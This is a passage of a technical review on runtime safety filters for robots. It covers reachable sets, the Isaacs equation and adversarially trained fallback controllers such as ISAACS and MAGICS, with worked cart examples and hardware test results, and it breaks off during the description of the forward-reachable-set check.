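# Runtime verification of learned safety controllers against reachable sets and worst-case disturbances

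## Safety filters, reachable sets and worst-case disturbances

A safety filter is a program that monitors a robot or vehicle and intervenes when the next action could make a failure unavoidable. It works with two controllers. The task policy does the job, such as carrying a parcel across a room, and may ignore safety altogether. The fallback policy only tries to avoid failure, and will brake or swerve regardless of the effect on the parcel. At every control cycle, many times a second, the filter receives the task policy's proposed action. It either passes the action on or overrides it, by modifying it or substituting the fallback policy's action.

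*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a survey of the field, divides a safety filter's work into monitoring (is the proposed action dangerous?) and intervention (what to do if it is). Safety filters are appealing because engineers can build one for a machine and then run any task policy behind it, including one that is still learning by trial and error.

Engineers can compute an ideal safety filter for simple machines, but the computation is infeasible for a drone or a walking robot. The fallback policy is therefore now often a neural network trained in simulation. Such a network has no safety guarantee of its own, so something else has to check it, and researchers disagree about what that should be.

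### The model and the disturbance bound

The analysis starts from a model of how the machine moves. The state x collects the numbers that suffice to predict what happens next: position and speed for a cart on a track, a few dozen positions, angles and rates for a four-legged robot. The control u is whatever the controller sets, such as motor torque, within the limits of the actuators. The disturbance d is any influence that the controller does not choose. One time step later the state is

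x' = f(x, u, d).

*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on four-legged robots, includes contact forces, terrain friction, manufacturing tolerances, uneven motor performance and errors in the robot's estimate of its own state in the disturbance d. Modelling error is also part of d. The disturbance bound D is the set of values that d may take. The survey by Hsu and colleagues notes that some choice of f and D will reproduce any recorded history of any machine. In the extreme case, D allows any next state. Such a model is never wrong, but it is useless because no guarantee about any controller is possible under it.

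The failure set F contains the states that the machine must never enter, such as falls and collisions. The safety margin g(x), usually the distance to the nearest obstacle, is negative exactly when the state x is in F. The failure set, the disturbance bound D and the permitted starting states together make up the operational design domain, which specifies all the conditions under which the designer guarantees safety. The guarantee covers every sequence of disturbances within D for all future time, but does not apply if a disturbance exceeds D, such as a stronger wind than D allows.

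A probabilistic guarantee is weaker because it allows a small chance of failure even when every assumption holds. Hsu and colleagues think this is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car, because the extreme events that matter most on a road are rare enough for a statistical assessment to miss.

### The maximal safe set and the Isaacs equation

Being outside the failure set now is not enough. A drone that is flying at a wall too fast to stop has not failed yet, but it will. The useful object is the maximal safe set: all states from which some controller can avoid failure under every disturbance within the bound. Written out, a state x belongs to it if

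there exists a control policy such that, for every disturbance policy and at every later time, the state lies outside F.

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022) call the order of these quantifiers crucial in *ISAACS*, the paper that introduced one of the main training schemes. A single control policy has to keep the system safe under every disturbance. If the order were reversed, so that each disturbance could have its own control policy, the controller would in effect know the disturbance in advance.

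Whether a starting point is safe can depend on whether the controller must choose its action before seeing the disturbance. For example, a robot stands in the middle of a platform that extends one metre to either side. At each step its motor moves it exactly one metre left or right, and a gust does the same. A robot that cannot foresee the gust has to commit first, so the starting point is unsafe because a gust in the same direction would carry it two metres, over the edge. If the robot could see each gust first, the starting point would be safe because it could step the other way and end every step where it began.

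So far safety is a yes-or-no matter. Rufus Isaacs, who pioneered the study of pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, showed how to turn such a question into a number. Instead of asking whether a pursuer catches an evader, ask how close the pursuer gets when both play as well as they can. The same move gives the safety value V(x), the smallest safety margin ever reached from x when the controller plays its best and the disturbance its worst. The maximal safe set is then exactly the set where V(x) ≥ 0, and V satisfies the Isaacs equation:

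V(x) = max over u, min over d, of min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, d)) }.

The smallest margin from here on is the lower of the margin now, g(x), and the smallest margin from the next state on. The minimum over d takes the disturbance that makes that later margin smallest, and the maximum over u takes the action whose worst case is least bad. Because the minimum is inside the maximum, it is computed separately for each candidate action. The disturbance therefore reacts to the control, in the sense that the worst d can differ from one u to the next.

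The analysis lets the disturbance respond to the robot's control, although real wind does not. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on this kind of analysis, justifies this on the grounds that whatever control the robot applies, one of the possible disturbances will be the worst for it, and a guarantee has to cover that one. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) adopts a formulation in which the disturbance may respond to the current control but cannot anticipate later moves. Safety against such a disturbance implies safety against any that depends on less information.

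### A cart and a wall

Derajić gives the example of a robot that moves along a line toward a wall, with no disturbance. Including a disturbance only requires subtracting its maximum from the braking deceleration. Suppose a cart approaches the wall at 3 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s², and faces a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction, perhaps from a slope or a gust.

A cart approaching a wall at 3 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² needs 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 m to stop if nothing disturbs it. If the disturbance pushes it toward the wall at full strength the whole way, its net deceleration falls to 1.5 m/s² and it needs 3²/(2 × 1.5) = 3 m. A cart approaching at any speed v is therefore safe when its distance from the wall is at least v²/3, and its safety value is that distance minus v²/3. A cart at rest or moving away is safe at any distance.

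If the cart is instead 2.5 m from the wall, still moving at 3 m/s, the safety margin g is 2.5 m but the safety value is −0.5 m. In still air the cart would stop 25 cm short of the wall, but in the worst case it hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s. Whether this state counts as safe depends on the disturbance bound. If the bound is raised to 1 m/s², the cart needs 4.5 m to stop. At 1.5 m/s² it needs 9 m, and at 2 m/s² no distance is enough. People disagree about where to set the bound for a real machine.

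The Isaacs equation can be checked by hand here. If the cart starts on the edge of the safe set, 3 m from the wall at 3 m/s, and brakes fully against the worst disturbance, after half a second it is 1.69 m from the wall at 2.25 m/s. Since 2.25²/3 is also 1.69, the safety value is still zero. The cart stays on the edge of the safe set until it stops just as it touches the wall. Gentler braking against the same disturbance would have taken the value below zero.

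### Backward and forward reachable sets

Reachability analysis can run forward or backward in time. Working backward from the failure set gives the backward reachable set, which contains the states from which the disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does. Strictly, this set covers failure at one particular moment, and the version that covers failure at any moment up to a time limit is called the "backward reachable tube". For the cart, with a long enough limit, the tube contains every state closer to the wall than v²/3. The states outside the tube form the maximal safe set.

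A forward-reachable set contains every state the machine could be in after a given time, starting from its present state and following a fixed control policy, under any disturbance within the bound. For example, when the cart is 3.5 m from the wall, approaching it at 3 m/s under full braking, its deceleration may be anything from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s². After one second it is between 1.25 and 1.75 m from the wall and moving at between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s. In the worst case it stops after two seconds, half a metre from the wall. None of the forward-reachable sets touches the wall, which proves that braking is safe from this state.

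The backward calculation searches over all controllers and determines which states are safe, covering every state at once. The forward calculation needs far less computation because it tests a single controller from a single state, but its result holds only for that controller. For example, the forward sets would show a fallback policy that braked at half strength hitting the wall from 3.5 m, even though a better controller could have stopped.

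In *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, Mitchell (2006) determined when each direction is reliable for safety analysis. If the input is treated as worst-case, both forward and backward constructions work. If the input is chosen to keep the system safe, as a good controller's is, only the backward tube always gives the correct answer. Fixing the fallback policy in advance leaves the disturbance as the only free input, so forward sets are a valid way to check the fallback.

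### The exact filter

Once V is known everywhere, the filter takes two lines:

- If min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) ≥ 0 for the task policy's action u, pass u.
- Otherwise apply the fallback action, the one that maximises this same minimum.

Suppose the cart is 6 m from the wall, moving towards it at 3 m/s, and its task policy proposes to coast for half a second. In the worst case, the cart ends up 4.44 m from the wall at 3.25 m/s and needs 3.52 m to stop, so the filter allows the action. If the task policy then proposes to coast for another half second, the cart could end up 2.75 m from the wall at 3.5 m/s and need 4.08 m to stop, so the filter brakes instead.

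The guarantee is recursive because every action the filter passes keeps the state inside the safe set, so the fallback is still available at the next cycle. In their survey, Hsu and colleagues state the general result that a perfect filter exists, which they also call "least-restrictive". This filter blocks only the actions that could take the state out of the maximal safe set, and a task policy behind it can still achieve the best performance compatible with safety.

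This is the standard for measuring conservativeness, the degree to which a filter forbids safe actions. Safety alone is easy to achieve. A robot that never moves will not collide with anything fixed, but the survey notes that some customers may be dissatisfied with it.

In *ISAACS*, Hsu and colleagues give a version of the exact filter that switches controllers when the safety value drops below a threshold slightly above zero, to allow for numerical error and control delay. If the task policy keeps pushing against the edge of the safe set, even the exact filter switches back and forth between the two controllers, which makes the motion jerky.

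### Why grids stop at five or six variables

The safety value has a formula for the cart, but not for most machines. The standard method for those is to lay a grid over the state space, store g at every grid point, and apply the Isaacs equation (or its continuous-time counterpart) repeatedly. Each sweep extends the horizon by one time step, and the computation ends when the values stop changing. The error shrinks as the grid gets finer.

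Computing reachable sets on a grid becomes impractical as variables are added, because the number of grid points grows exponentially. With 101 points per variable, a grid has 101² = 10,201 points for two variables, over a hundred million for four, and over a trillion for six. Storing one four-byte number at each point of the six-variable grid takes more than four terabytes.

In *OptimizedDP*, Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022) solved problems with six variables using a solver that avoids storing intermediate results. They regard six as the practical limit on a personal computer with 32 GB of memory. At four bytes per number, a six-variable table with about 44 points per variable would fill that memory. Adding a seventh variable at the same resolution would require about 44 times as much.

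Faster hardware has limited benefit. The graphics-processor solver in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) handles a four-variable problem in 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable. With 51 points per variable, it takes 220 milliseconds, nearly seven times the length of one cycle for a controller running at 30 cycles per second. Weekly and Bayen write that the exponential scaling is "unchanged by this work".

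A stored table is valid only for the obstacles, model and disturbance bound used to compute it, so a change in any of them requires a new table. Their solver eases this problem because it can recompute a three-variable table about a hundred times a second.

Real machines are well beyond this range. According to Nguyen and colleagues, accurate drone flight requires 12 state variables and legged walking requires 30 to 50. Their four-legged robot has 36, so even a crude grid with ten points per variable would have 10³⁶ points. Earlier filters for legged robots used simplified models with fewer variables, so they protect the robot only near the motions those models describe, such as a steady gait.

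### Four views on checking a learned substitute

Neural networks can replace the grid, with a critic network estimating the safety value and another network serving as the fallback policy. The two are typically trained together against a learned adversary that supplies the disturbances. They are easy to put into the exact filter, but its safety proof then no longer applies. A critic that overestimated the cart's safety value by half a metre would accept the state at 2.5 m and 3 m/s, from which the worst disturbance makes a crash unavoidable. For this reason, Hsu and colleagues call such a filter "best-effort" in *ISAACS*.

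Four views have emerged on how to make up for the missing proof:

- **Examine all disturbances.** Hsu and colleagues treat the learned fallback as an "untrusted oracle". While the robot runs, their filter computes the fallback's forward-reachable sets and passes a task action only if those sets stay clear of failure.
- **Simulate one match.** Nguyen and colleagues play out a single simulated future between the fallback and the learned adversary, reasoning that a strategy which beats the worst opponent beats all the others too.
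- **Rely on the learned value.** Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, let the critic's estimates decide at runtime which actions are acceptable, without simulating the future at all.
- **Certify the learned safe set beforehand.** *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) verifies neural safety filters with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses results on test cases to bound how often a prediction will be wrong on new ones.

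## Training a safety controller and an adversary together

The fallback policy, the critic and the learned adversary train together in simulation before the robot first moves. The adversary learns to make the controller fail. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same kind of training, credits the idea to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues trained a stabilising controller together with a destabilising opponent.

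In reinforcement learning, a network acts in a simulator, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. The score is usually a sum of rewards over time, which is a poor measure of safety because a robot that walks for a minute and then falls can score higher than one that stands still. In 2019, Jaime Fisac and colleagues replaced the sum with the smallest safety margin during the run. That let them approximate the safety value for systems with up to 18 state variables, though without disturbances. ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety) reintroduces an adversary that chooses the disturbances.

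### The three networks of ISAACS

The controller network receives the state x and returns a probability distribution over actions u. The adversary network receives the same state and returns a distribution over disturbances d within the bound. The critic receives the state, an action and a disturbance, and returns Q(x, u, d), an estimate of the safety value of the next state.

The critic needs u and d as inputs because the simulator is usually a black box that returns the next state but not its derivatives. The critic is a neural network, so it can be differentiated during training to find which small change in u would raise the safety value and which small change in d would lower it.

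All three networks are small. For a simulated race car with five state variables, Hsu and colleagues use three layers of 256 neurons for each policy and three layers of 128 for the critic. They report a total of 69,634 parameters, or 284 KB. Their grid solution for the same car stores about 91 million values in 0.7 GB.

### One training episode, step by step

An episode for the car lasts 200 time steps, or 20 simulated seconds, and goes as follows.

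1. Draw a starting state at random, and draw an adversary from a list of past and present ones.
2. At each time step, sample u from the controller and d from the adversary, and let the simulator compute the next state x' and its safety margin g'.
3. Store the transition (x, u, d, x', g') in the replay buffer, a memory of past experience.
4. Draw batches of stored transitions at random and use them to adjust the networks.

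The buffer can mix transitions from many stages of training because the physics that leads from x, u and d to x' does not depend on which networks chose u and d.

The critic learns by regression. For each stored transition its output Q(x, u, d) moves towards the target

y = (1 − γ) g' + γ min{ g', Q(x', u', d') },

where u' and d' are the actions that the current controller and the current adversary would take in x'. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose a transition of the cart ends with the wall 2.2 m away, and the critic estimates that the margin will later fall to −0.4 m. With γ = 0.99 the target is 0.01 × 2.2 + 0.99 × (−0.4) = −0.374 m, so the critic learns that the earlier state was already lost. The Q on the right-hand side comes from a second copy of the critic that follows the first one slowly, since a network that chases its own latest output tends to become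 unstable.

In place of the Isaacs equation's maximum over u and minimum over d, the target uses the actions chosen by the two policy networks, because searching over every action at every update would be too slow. ISAACS therefore relies on these networks to supply the best control and the worst disturbance. If the adversary fails to find the worst disturbance, the critic learns a value that is too high, and the controller then trains on that value.

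The two policies have opposed losses. Training adjusts the controller to reduce the average of

−Q(x, ũ, d) + α_u log π_u(ũ | x)

and the adversary to reduce the average of

Q(x, u, d̃) + α_d log π_d(d̃ | x).

A tilde marks a fresh sample from the network being updated, while the other player's action comes from the buffer. The first term of each loss trains the controller to raise Q and the adversary to lower it. The second is an entropy term, whose logarithm is high when a network puts all its probability on one action, so it pushes both players to keep trying alternatives. Its weights α_u and α_d shrink during training, so both players explore less over time.

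ISAACS updates the critic and the adversary at every gradient step, but the controller only at every τ-th step. In the Isaacs equation, the disturbance responds to the control, but the adversary network in ISAACS receives only the state, not the action the controller has just sampled. The update schedule compensates for this by giving the adversary time to adapt to the controller between controller updates, as a follower adapts to a leader.

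Joint training begins with pretrained networks. For the car, Hsu and colleagues first trained a controller with no disturbance, then trained an adversary to attack that frozen controller, and then trained both together. An untrained controller crashes under almost any disturbance, so an adversary would presumably learn little from beating it.

### The leaderboard of past opponents

A controller trained only against the newest adversary can specialise against it and lose its ability to handle older attacks. ISAACS therefore keeps a leaderboard with separate lists of controllers and adversaries from earlier stages. It periodically adds the current controller and adversary, runs several episodes for each new pairing, and records how often the controller fails. It ranks each policy by its win rate against all opponents on the other list, and drops the lowest-ranked policy when a list is full.

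ISAACS then applies a softmax to the win rates to choose which adversary plays the next episodes. Adversary i is chosen with probability proportional to exp(mᵢ), where mᵢ is its win rate. Three adversaries that win 90, 60 and 30 per cent of their games would play about 44, 32 and 24 per cent of the episodes. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the strongest adversary is at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the weakest, so old attacks keep appearing in training.

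The controller's loss uses d from transitions stored in the buffer, which include these old attacks, so the controller improves against the whole mixture of past adversaries. But the critic's target always uses d' from the newest adversary.

### The reach–avoid target for walking robots

The training target above only requires the controller to avoid failure. When Nguyen and colleagues put a controller trained this way on a four-legged robot, it overreacted and flipped the robot over before anyone had pulled on it.

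Their remedy was to add a target set, made up of states in which a simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. For the quadruped these are crouched stances with all four feet on the ground. A second margin ℓ(x) is zero or positive exactly in the target set, and becomes negative when, for example, the torso moves or turns too fast. The safety margin g(x) is based on the height of twelve points above the ground: the eight corners of a box around the torso and the four knees. The score of a simulated game is

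max over τ of min{ ℓ(x_τ), min over s ≤ τ of g(x_s) }.

The value at each moment τ is the lower of the target margin at τ and the smallest safety margin up to τ. The score is the highest of these values. It is zero or positive exactly when the robot reaches the target set without failing on the way. The score excludes anything after the robot reaches the target set, because the simple controller then takes over.

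The critic's target changes accordingly, with ℓ' for the target margin in x':

y = (1 − γ) min{ ℓ', g' } + γ min{ g', max{ ℓ', Q(x', u', d') } }.

The rest of the training scheme stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues say the reach–avoid controllers behave better on the robot because they steer it toward a stable stance.

### Which way discounting errs

The exact Isaacs equation has no discount factor, but training needs one because the exact equation also has false solutions. For example, if the margin g is never below −10, then V = −10 in every state satisfies the equation, since the lower of g and −10 is always −10. A critic that started out far too pessimistic could therefore remain so. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) proves that with a discount factor γ below 1, each exact update shrinks the largest gap across states between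 any two estimates of V to at most γ times its size. The discounted equation therefore has only one solution, which the paper shows tends to the true safety value as γ goes to 1.

For any γ below 1 the solution is somewhat wrong, and the direction of the error depends on the target. Write V' for the value of the next state when the controller plays its best and the disturbance its worst. For the avoid-only value, the Isaacs equation then reads

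V = min{ g, V' },

and its discounted version reads

V_γ = (1 − γ) g + γ min{ g, V_γ' }.

Substituting the true value V into the right-hand side of the discounted equation gives (1 − γ) g + γV. The smallest margin from now on cannot exceed the margin now, so V ≤ g, and the result is at least V. One update therefore raises the value or leaves it unchanged. A higher input to the update never produces a lower output, so further updates never lower the value, and it converges to V_γ. Hence V_γ ≥ V in every state, and the discounted avoid-only value is too optimistic.

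The same argument gives the opposite result for the reach–avoid value, which satisfies V = min{ g, max{ ℓ, V' } }. Substituting V into the discounted equation gives (1 − γ) min{ ℓ, g } + γV. Since max{ ℓ, V' } is at least ℓ, V is at least min{ ℓ, g }, so the result is at most V. Repeated updates lower the value further, so the discounted reach–avoid value is too conservative.

γ can be interpreted as the probability that the game continues after each step. If an avoid-only game stops early, the controller keeps its current margin and avoids any failure that would have come later. If a reach–avoid game stops early, the controller gets a bad score unless it is already in the target set.

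The size of the error can matter. The cart that is 2.5 m from the wall at 3 m/s has a true safety value of −0.5 m. With time steps of 0.1 s, its discounted value works out as follows:

| γ | Discounted safety value |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | −0.48 m |
| 0.99 | −0.29 m |
| 0.95 | +0.37 m |
| 0.9 | +0.93 m |

At γ = 0.95 even a perfectly trained critic would call this state safe.

The opposite error can occur when a robot is certain to reach its target set in k steps. Suppose its safety margin is 1 throughout, and its target margin is −1 until it arrives and 1 from then on. Its true reach–avoid value is 1, but its discounted value is 2γᵏ − 1, which is negative when γ = 0.99 and k is at least 69. At 100 steps per second, the rate at which Nguyen and colleagues simulate their quadrupeds, a robot only 0.7 seconds away from a safe stance would be classified as unable to reach it safely.

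These signs hold for exact solutions of the discounted equations, but a trained network adds its own errors in either direction. On the race car, the avoid-only critic mostly erred on the side of caution, which discounting cannot explain.

### Why the two players can go round in circles

If an adversary learns to push a robot from the left, the controller learns to lean left. Pushing from the right then works better, so the adversary switches sides and the controller learns to lean right, which makes pushing from the left effective again. Wang and colleagues warn that naive adversarial training can oscillate so severely that it never converges.

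A game with one adjustable weight per player shows the mechanism. Let the controller's weight be θ, the adversary's weight ψ, and the outcome

J = ½θ² + 2θψ + ½ψ²,

which the controller tries to raise and the adversary to lower. Whatever θ is, the adversary's best reply is ψ = −2θ, which brings J down to −1.5θ². The controller can therefore do no better than θ = 0.

Gradient training does not necessarily reach the solution. It moves θ at the rate θ + 2ψ and ψ at the rate −τ(2θ + ψ), where τ is the ratio of the adversary's learning rate to the controller's. If both learn at the same speed, the pair orbits the solution forever, and with steps of finite size it slowly spirals outwards. If the adversary learns twice as fast, the pair spirals in, provided the steps are small enough. For a fixed ψ, the controller gains by moving θ away from zero, and it keeps doing so until the adversary's response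 catches up, which happens sooner when the adversary learns faster.

The slow controller updates in ISAACS have this effect. The leaderboard helps in another way, by bringing back the push from the left after the adversary has stopped using it. Neither method has been proven to make training settle.

### What MAGICS proves

MAGICS keeps the three networks but changes how they are trained. The adversary's learning rate is a fixed multiple of the controller's, like τ in the game above. Each policy also trains on fresh actions from the other, whereas ISAACS takes the opponent's action from the buffer.

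The other change concerns the critic. Its target contains u' and d', so its loss depends on the two policies, and the policies in turn adapt to the critic. An ordinary gradient ignores this and treats the policies as fixed. MAGICS instead uses the total derivative

∇L − h₁ᵀ H⁻¹ h₂.

Here ∇L is the ordinary gradient of the critic's loss. H contains the second derivatives of the policies' objective J with respect to their own weights, h₁ describes how a change in the critic alters the policies' gradients, and h₂ describes how the critic's loss depends on the policies' weights. The correction accounts for how both policies would respond to a change in the critic. In the version for soft actor-critic, the family of algorithms that ISAACS belongs to, computing the correction in full takes about 10.5 times as much computation per step as the ordinary gradient. Approximating H reduces this to about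 1.8 times.

Wang and colleagues prove that this procedure converges, with probability one, to a strict local minimax point. At such a point, no small change to the adversary's weights would make it more harmful, and no small change to the controller's weights would help once the adversary had adjusted to it. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The networks start close enough to such a point.
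- The adversary learns faster than the controller by more than a certain ratio. The ratio depends on the curvature of the objective at the solution, so nobody knows it before training.
- The gradients change smoothly with the weights, and their sampling noise averages to zero.
- The learning rates shrink over time, but slowly enough that training does not stall early, and the critic's shrinks fastest.

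A companion result covers points where all the gradients are zero but which are not local minimax points. If the adversary is fast enough, these points are unstable, so a small random nudge is enough to move training away from them.

This kind of convergence is better than endless cycling, but it does not guarantee that the adversary finds the worst disturbance. Suppose a push from the left brings a robot close to falling and a push from the right knocks it over. If the adversary has learned to push from the left, gradually changing the push to come from the right may first take it through directions that hardly disturb the robot. In that case, every small change to the adversary weakens the attack, so training converges, as the theorem guarantees, without the adversary finding the push that knocks the robot over.

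The training objective is also an average over the states in the replay buffer, whereas the Isaacs equation requires the worst disturbance in each state separately. An adversary network of limited size may do well on average but produce weak disturbances in rare states. Wang and colleagues mention conditions under which a faster adversary guarantees convergence from any starting point. The controller's objective would have to be strongly concave or satisfy a related condition, which cannot be expected of deep networks in general, and training would still converge only to a local minimax.

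### MAGICS in tests

In one of Wang and colleagues' simulated games, MAGICS did not train the most harmful adversary for its own controller. The controller has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there while the adversary applies an opposing torque. Wang and colleagues compared MAGICS with an ablation that keeps the faster-learning adversary but uses the ordinary critic gradient. When trained with advantage actor-critic, a simpler learning algorithm, the MAGICS controller won 78.8 per cent of its games against its own adversary but only 67.4 per cent against the ablation's.

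The MAGICS controller did better than the alternatives in this version of the game. Against the MAGICS adversary, it won 78.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the baseline controller. With soft actor-critic, its lead was much smaller, at 66.5 to 61.3 per cent. The gains were larger on a simulated two-legged runner, where the MAGICS controller earned an average reward of about 1,444 against the MAGICS adversary and the baseline controller earned about 990.

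Wang and colleagues tested MAGICS against ISAACS on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Both controllers had the same network architecture and trained for 1.5 million steps in the same simulator, with tugging forces of up to 50 N. A person then pulled the robot with a rope from various angles. The MAGICS controller kept the robot upright for the full 25 seconds, through a peak force above 120 N, while the ISAACS controller failed at a peak below 120 N. A person cannot repeat the same sequence of pulls, and the published comparison shows only one record of forces per controller. These results are encouraging for MAGICS, but they are too little evidence to support the paper's claim that it "consistently" outperforms ISAACS.

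### Random disturbances instead of an adversary

Domain randomisation is simpler and more common than training a controller against an adversary to make it robust. It draws disturbances at random during training, so it needs no second player and the training cannot cycle. However, random disturbances rarely add up to anything close to the worst case.

If the cart again brakes from 3 m/s, with a new disturbance drawn at random every 0.1 s from the full range of ±0.5 m/s², the disturbances largely cancel. The cart stops after about 2.25 m, with a standard deviation of about 10 cm. The worst-case stopping distance is 3 m, more than seven standard deviations higher. A controller trained on such random disturbances would in practice never learn that it needs the extra distance.

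The chance of hitting the worst case falls exponentially with the number of disturbance components, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Suppose that real harm requires each of five components to be in the most harmful tenth of its range. A uniform draw meets this condition once in 100,000 time steps on average, and the probability of meeting it ten times in a row is 10⁻⁵⁰.

Hsu and colleagues compared the two methods on their simulated car, which has to avoid five box-shaped obstacles on a road 1.2 m wide. The disturbance acts on the rate of change of all five state variables. They tested each controller from 400 starting states under a range of disturbance bounds. As the bound grew, controllers trained with no disturbance or with random ones quickly became less safe. ISAACS controllers trained with larger bounds did better, and the one trained with the largest bound came close to the exact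 grid solution.

In hardware tests, Nguyen and colleagues pulled on a Ghost Robotics S40 quadruped from both sides, at low and high angles, and recorded the greatest force that each controller withstood. During training, the adversary's force had been limited to 50 N.

| Controller | Left, low | Left, high | Right, low | Right, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned against an adversary | 100.5 N | 150.3 N | 121.6 N | 121.9 N |
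| Learned with random disturbances | 46.4 N | 43 N | 57.2 N | 72.1 N |
| Walking task policy | 83.2 N | 96.9 N | 82.8 N | 59 N |
| Fixed crouched stance | 151.9 N | 173.7 N | 140.3 N | 142.6 N |
| Learned controller, then stance | 87.1 N | 61.1 N | 99.3 N | 59.1 N |

According to the paper's text, the adversarially trained controller withstands 150 N from all directions, but in the measurements it did so in only one. Even so, it withstood between 1.7 and 3.5 times as much force as the controller trained with random disturbances. That controller failed on the left side under pulls of less than 50 N, the bound it had trained for.

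The table also shows that the ordinary walking policy, which has no safety training, held out longer than the randomised controller in three of the four directions, so the randomised controller was a weak baseline. A robot that only held its crouch withstood more than any learned controller, but a robot in mid-stride has to get into the crouch first, so this result doesn't count against learning. The finished filter's fallback policy combines the learned controller with the crouch, and it withstood less than either part alone. Against high pulls from the right, it did worse than the randomised controller.

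The car experiment is better evidence than the tugging tests that training with an adversary improves on training with random disturbances, because it used a controlled disturbance bound and its results could be compared with an exact solution. The tugging tests support the same conclusion, but they involved few pulls and a weak baseline.

### Learning the task at the same time

ISAACS and MAGICS produce a controller that does nothing but stay safe. Some researchers train the safe set and the task policy together instead.

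Li and colleagues start with a method that cannot cycle. For a system with finitely many states and actions, they fix the controller, compute its safety value against its worst possible adversary, then improve the controller and repeat. The adversary's response is always fully computed before the controller changes, which is the extreme case of the faster adversary in MAGICS. Li and colleagues prove that the safety value never falls from one round to the next and that it converges to the best achievable value, up to the effect of discounting. This is a global worst-case guarantee, which MAGICS lacks, but it does not carry over to neural networks, where a learned adversary updated by a few gradient steps again replaces the full response.

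The resulting controller stays as far from danger as it can, which makes it of little use for completing a task. Li and colleagues observe that safety requires only an action with Q at or above zero, not the one with the highest Q. They therefore train a task policy to maximise its reward subject to that constraint, while the safe set is still being learned. On classic control tasks, this policy never violated a constraint under the learned adversary, whereas the baselines did so substantially. How much this result shows about safety depends on how strong the adversary was. Without an adversary, the policy performed about as well as the baselines.

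Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, go further and merge task and safety into a single value. Leaving out the averaging over random outcomes, their equation is

Q = (1 − γ) min{ r, g } + γ min{ r + V(x'), Q_safe },

where r is the task reward, V(x') is the joint value of the next state, and Q_safe is the safety value of the same policy. Reward counts only up to the ceiling that Q_safe sets. A policy that is heading for a failure has a negative ceiling, so no amount of reward can make it attractive.

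Q and Q_safe depend on each other, and a tiny change in Q can switch the policy to a different action and make Q_safe jump. Rao and colleagues therefore learn Q_safe on a fast timescale and Q on a slow one. They prove that, with finitely many states, learning converges to the best task performance any safe policy can achieve. The proof assumes, among other things, that learning comes close enough to a safe configuration and that the designer has multiplied the safety margin by a large enough factor. Too large a factor can make training numerically unstable, so in practice the designer has to tune it.

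The neural version builds on ISAACS and gives the adversary a faster learning rate, as MAGICS does. Across eleven simulated tasks with adversarial disturbances, its average violation cost per episode was never above 0.03. It earned more reward than a task policy behind a conventional safety filter in ten of the eleven tasks, for example 3,267 against 1,170 on a one-legged hopper. A jointly trained policy can learn to work near the edge of the safe set, where a filter would keep interrupting an ordinary task policy. However, engineers must train a new joint policy for each task.

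All of these methods need a simulator whose state and disturbance have physical meaning. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) extends adversarial training to robots that learn a predictive model of the world from camera images. The adversary perturbs the model's predictions within a set calibrated on data so that they are pessimistic but plausible. On a robot arm, the resulting safety filter reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent.

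## The case for checking every admissible disturbance with reachable sets

The runtime check in *ISAACS* rests on the fact that a poor learned adversary can lead to a crash, while a poor learned fallback policy only makes the filter step in too early if the filter checks every disturbance. Suppose the cart from the earlier example has a fallback that brakes at 1.5 m/s², although the brakes can deliver 2 m/s². Against the worst disturbance of 0.5 m/s², it needs 4.5 m to stop from 3 m/s, whereas a good fallback would need 3 m. A filter that tests this fallback against every disturbance will therefore intervene too early, which wastes time but causes no crash. Now suppose the fallback is perfect but the learned adversary pushes at only 0.25 m/s². The cart stops within 2.57 m in simulation, so a filter that tested only against this adversary would accept a state 2.8 m from the wall, and a full-strength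 disturbance would then cause a crash.

Because a weak controller makes the filter conservative, while a weak adversary can make it wrong, Hsu and colleagues treat the two networks differently at runtime. They use the learned controller to generate a plan for staying safe, then check the plan. They replace the learned adversary with forward-reachable sets, which cover every disturbance within the bound D, including those that no adversary found in training. The validity of the check therefore doesn't depend on how well training went, and if the controller had learned nothing useful, its plans would fail the check.

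### The check at each control cycle

The filter carries out five steps before it lets the task policy's action through.

1. **Simulate a reference.** Starting from the current state, apply the task policy's action for one step and the learned fallback's actions for the next H steps, with no disturbance. This gives reference states x̄₀, …, x̄_{H+1} and reference controls ū₀, …, ū_H.
2. **Linearise.** Let δ be the deviation of the real state from the reference, and δu a correction to the reference control. Near the reference, δ_{τ+1} = f_x δ_τ + f_u δu_τ + f_d d_τ + e_τ. The matrices f_x, f_u and f_d contain the model's derivatives at step τ, and e_τ is the linearisation error, everything the linear terms miss.
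3. **Compute a tracking controller.** This is a matrix K_τ that turns a deviation into a correction, δu_τ = K_τ δ_τ. Hsu and colleagues use the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method that weighs large deviations against large corrections.
4. **Propagate the set of possible deviations.** With A = f_x + f_u K and B = f_d, the sets follow the recursion

R_{τ+1} = A_τ R_τ ⊕ B_τ D ⊕ E_τ, starting from R₁ = B₀ D,

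where E_τ is a box that contains every possible linearisation error at step τ. The reference states with these sets around them form a tube.

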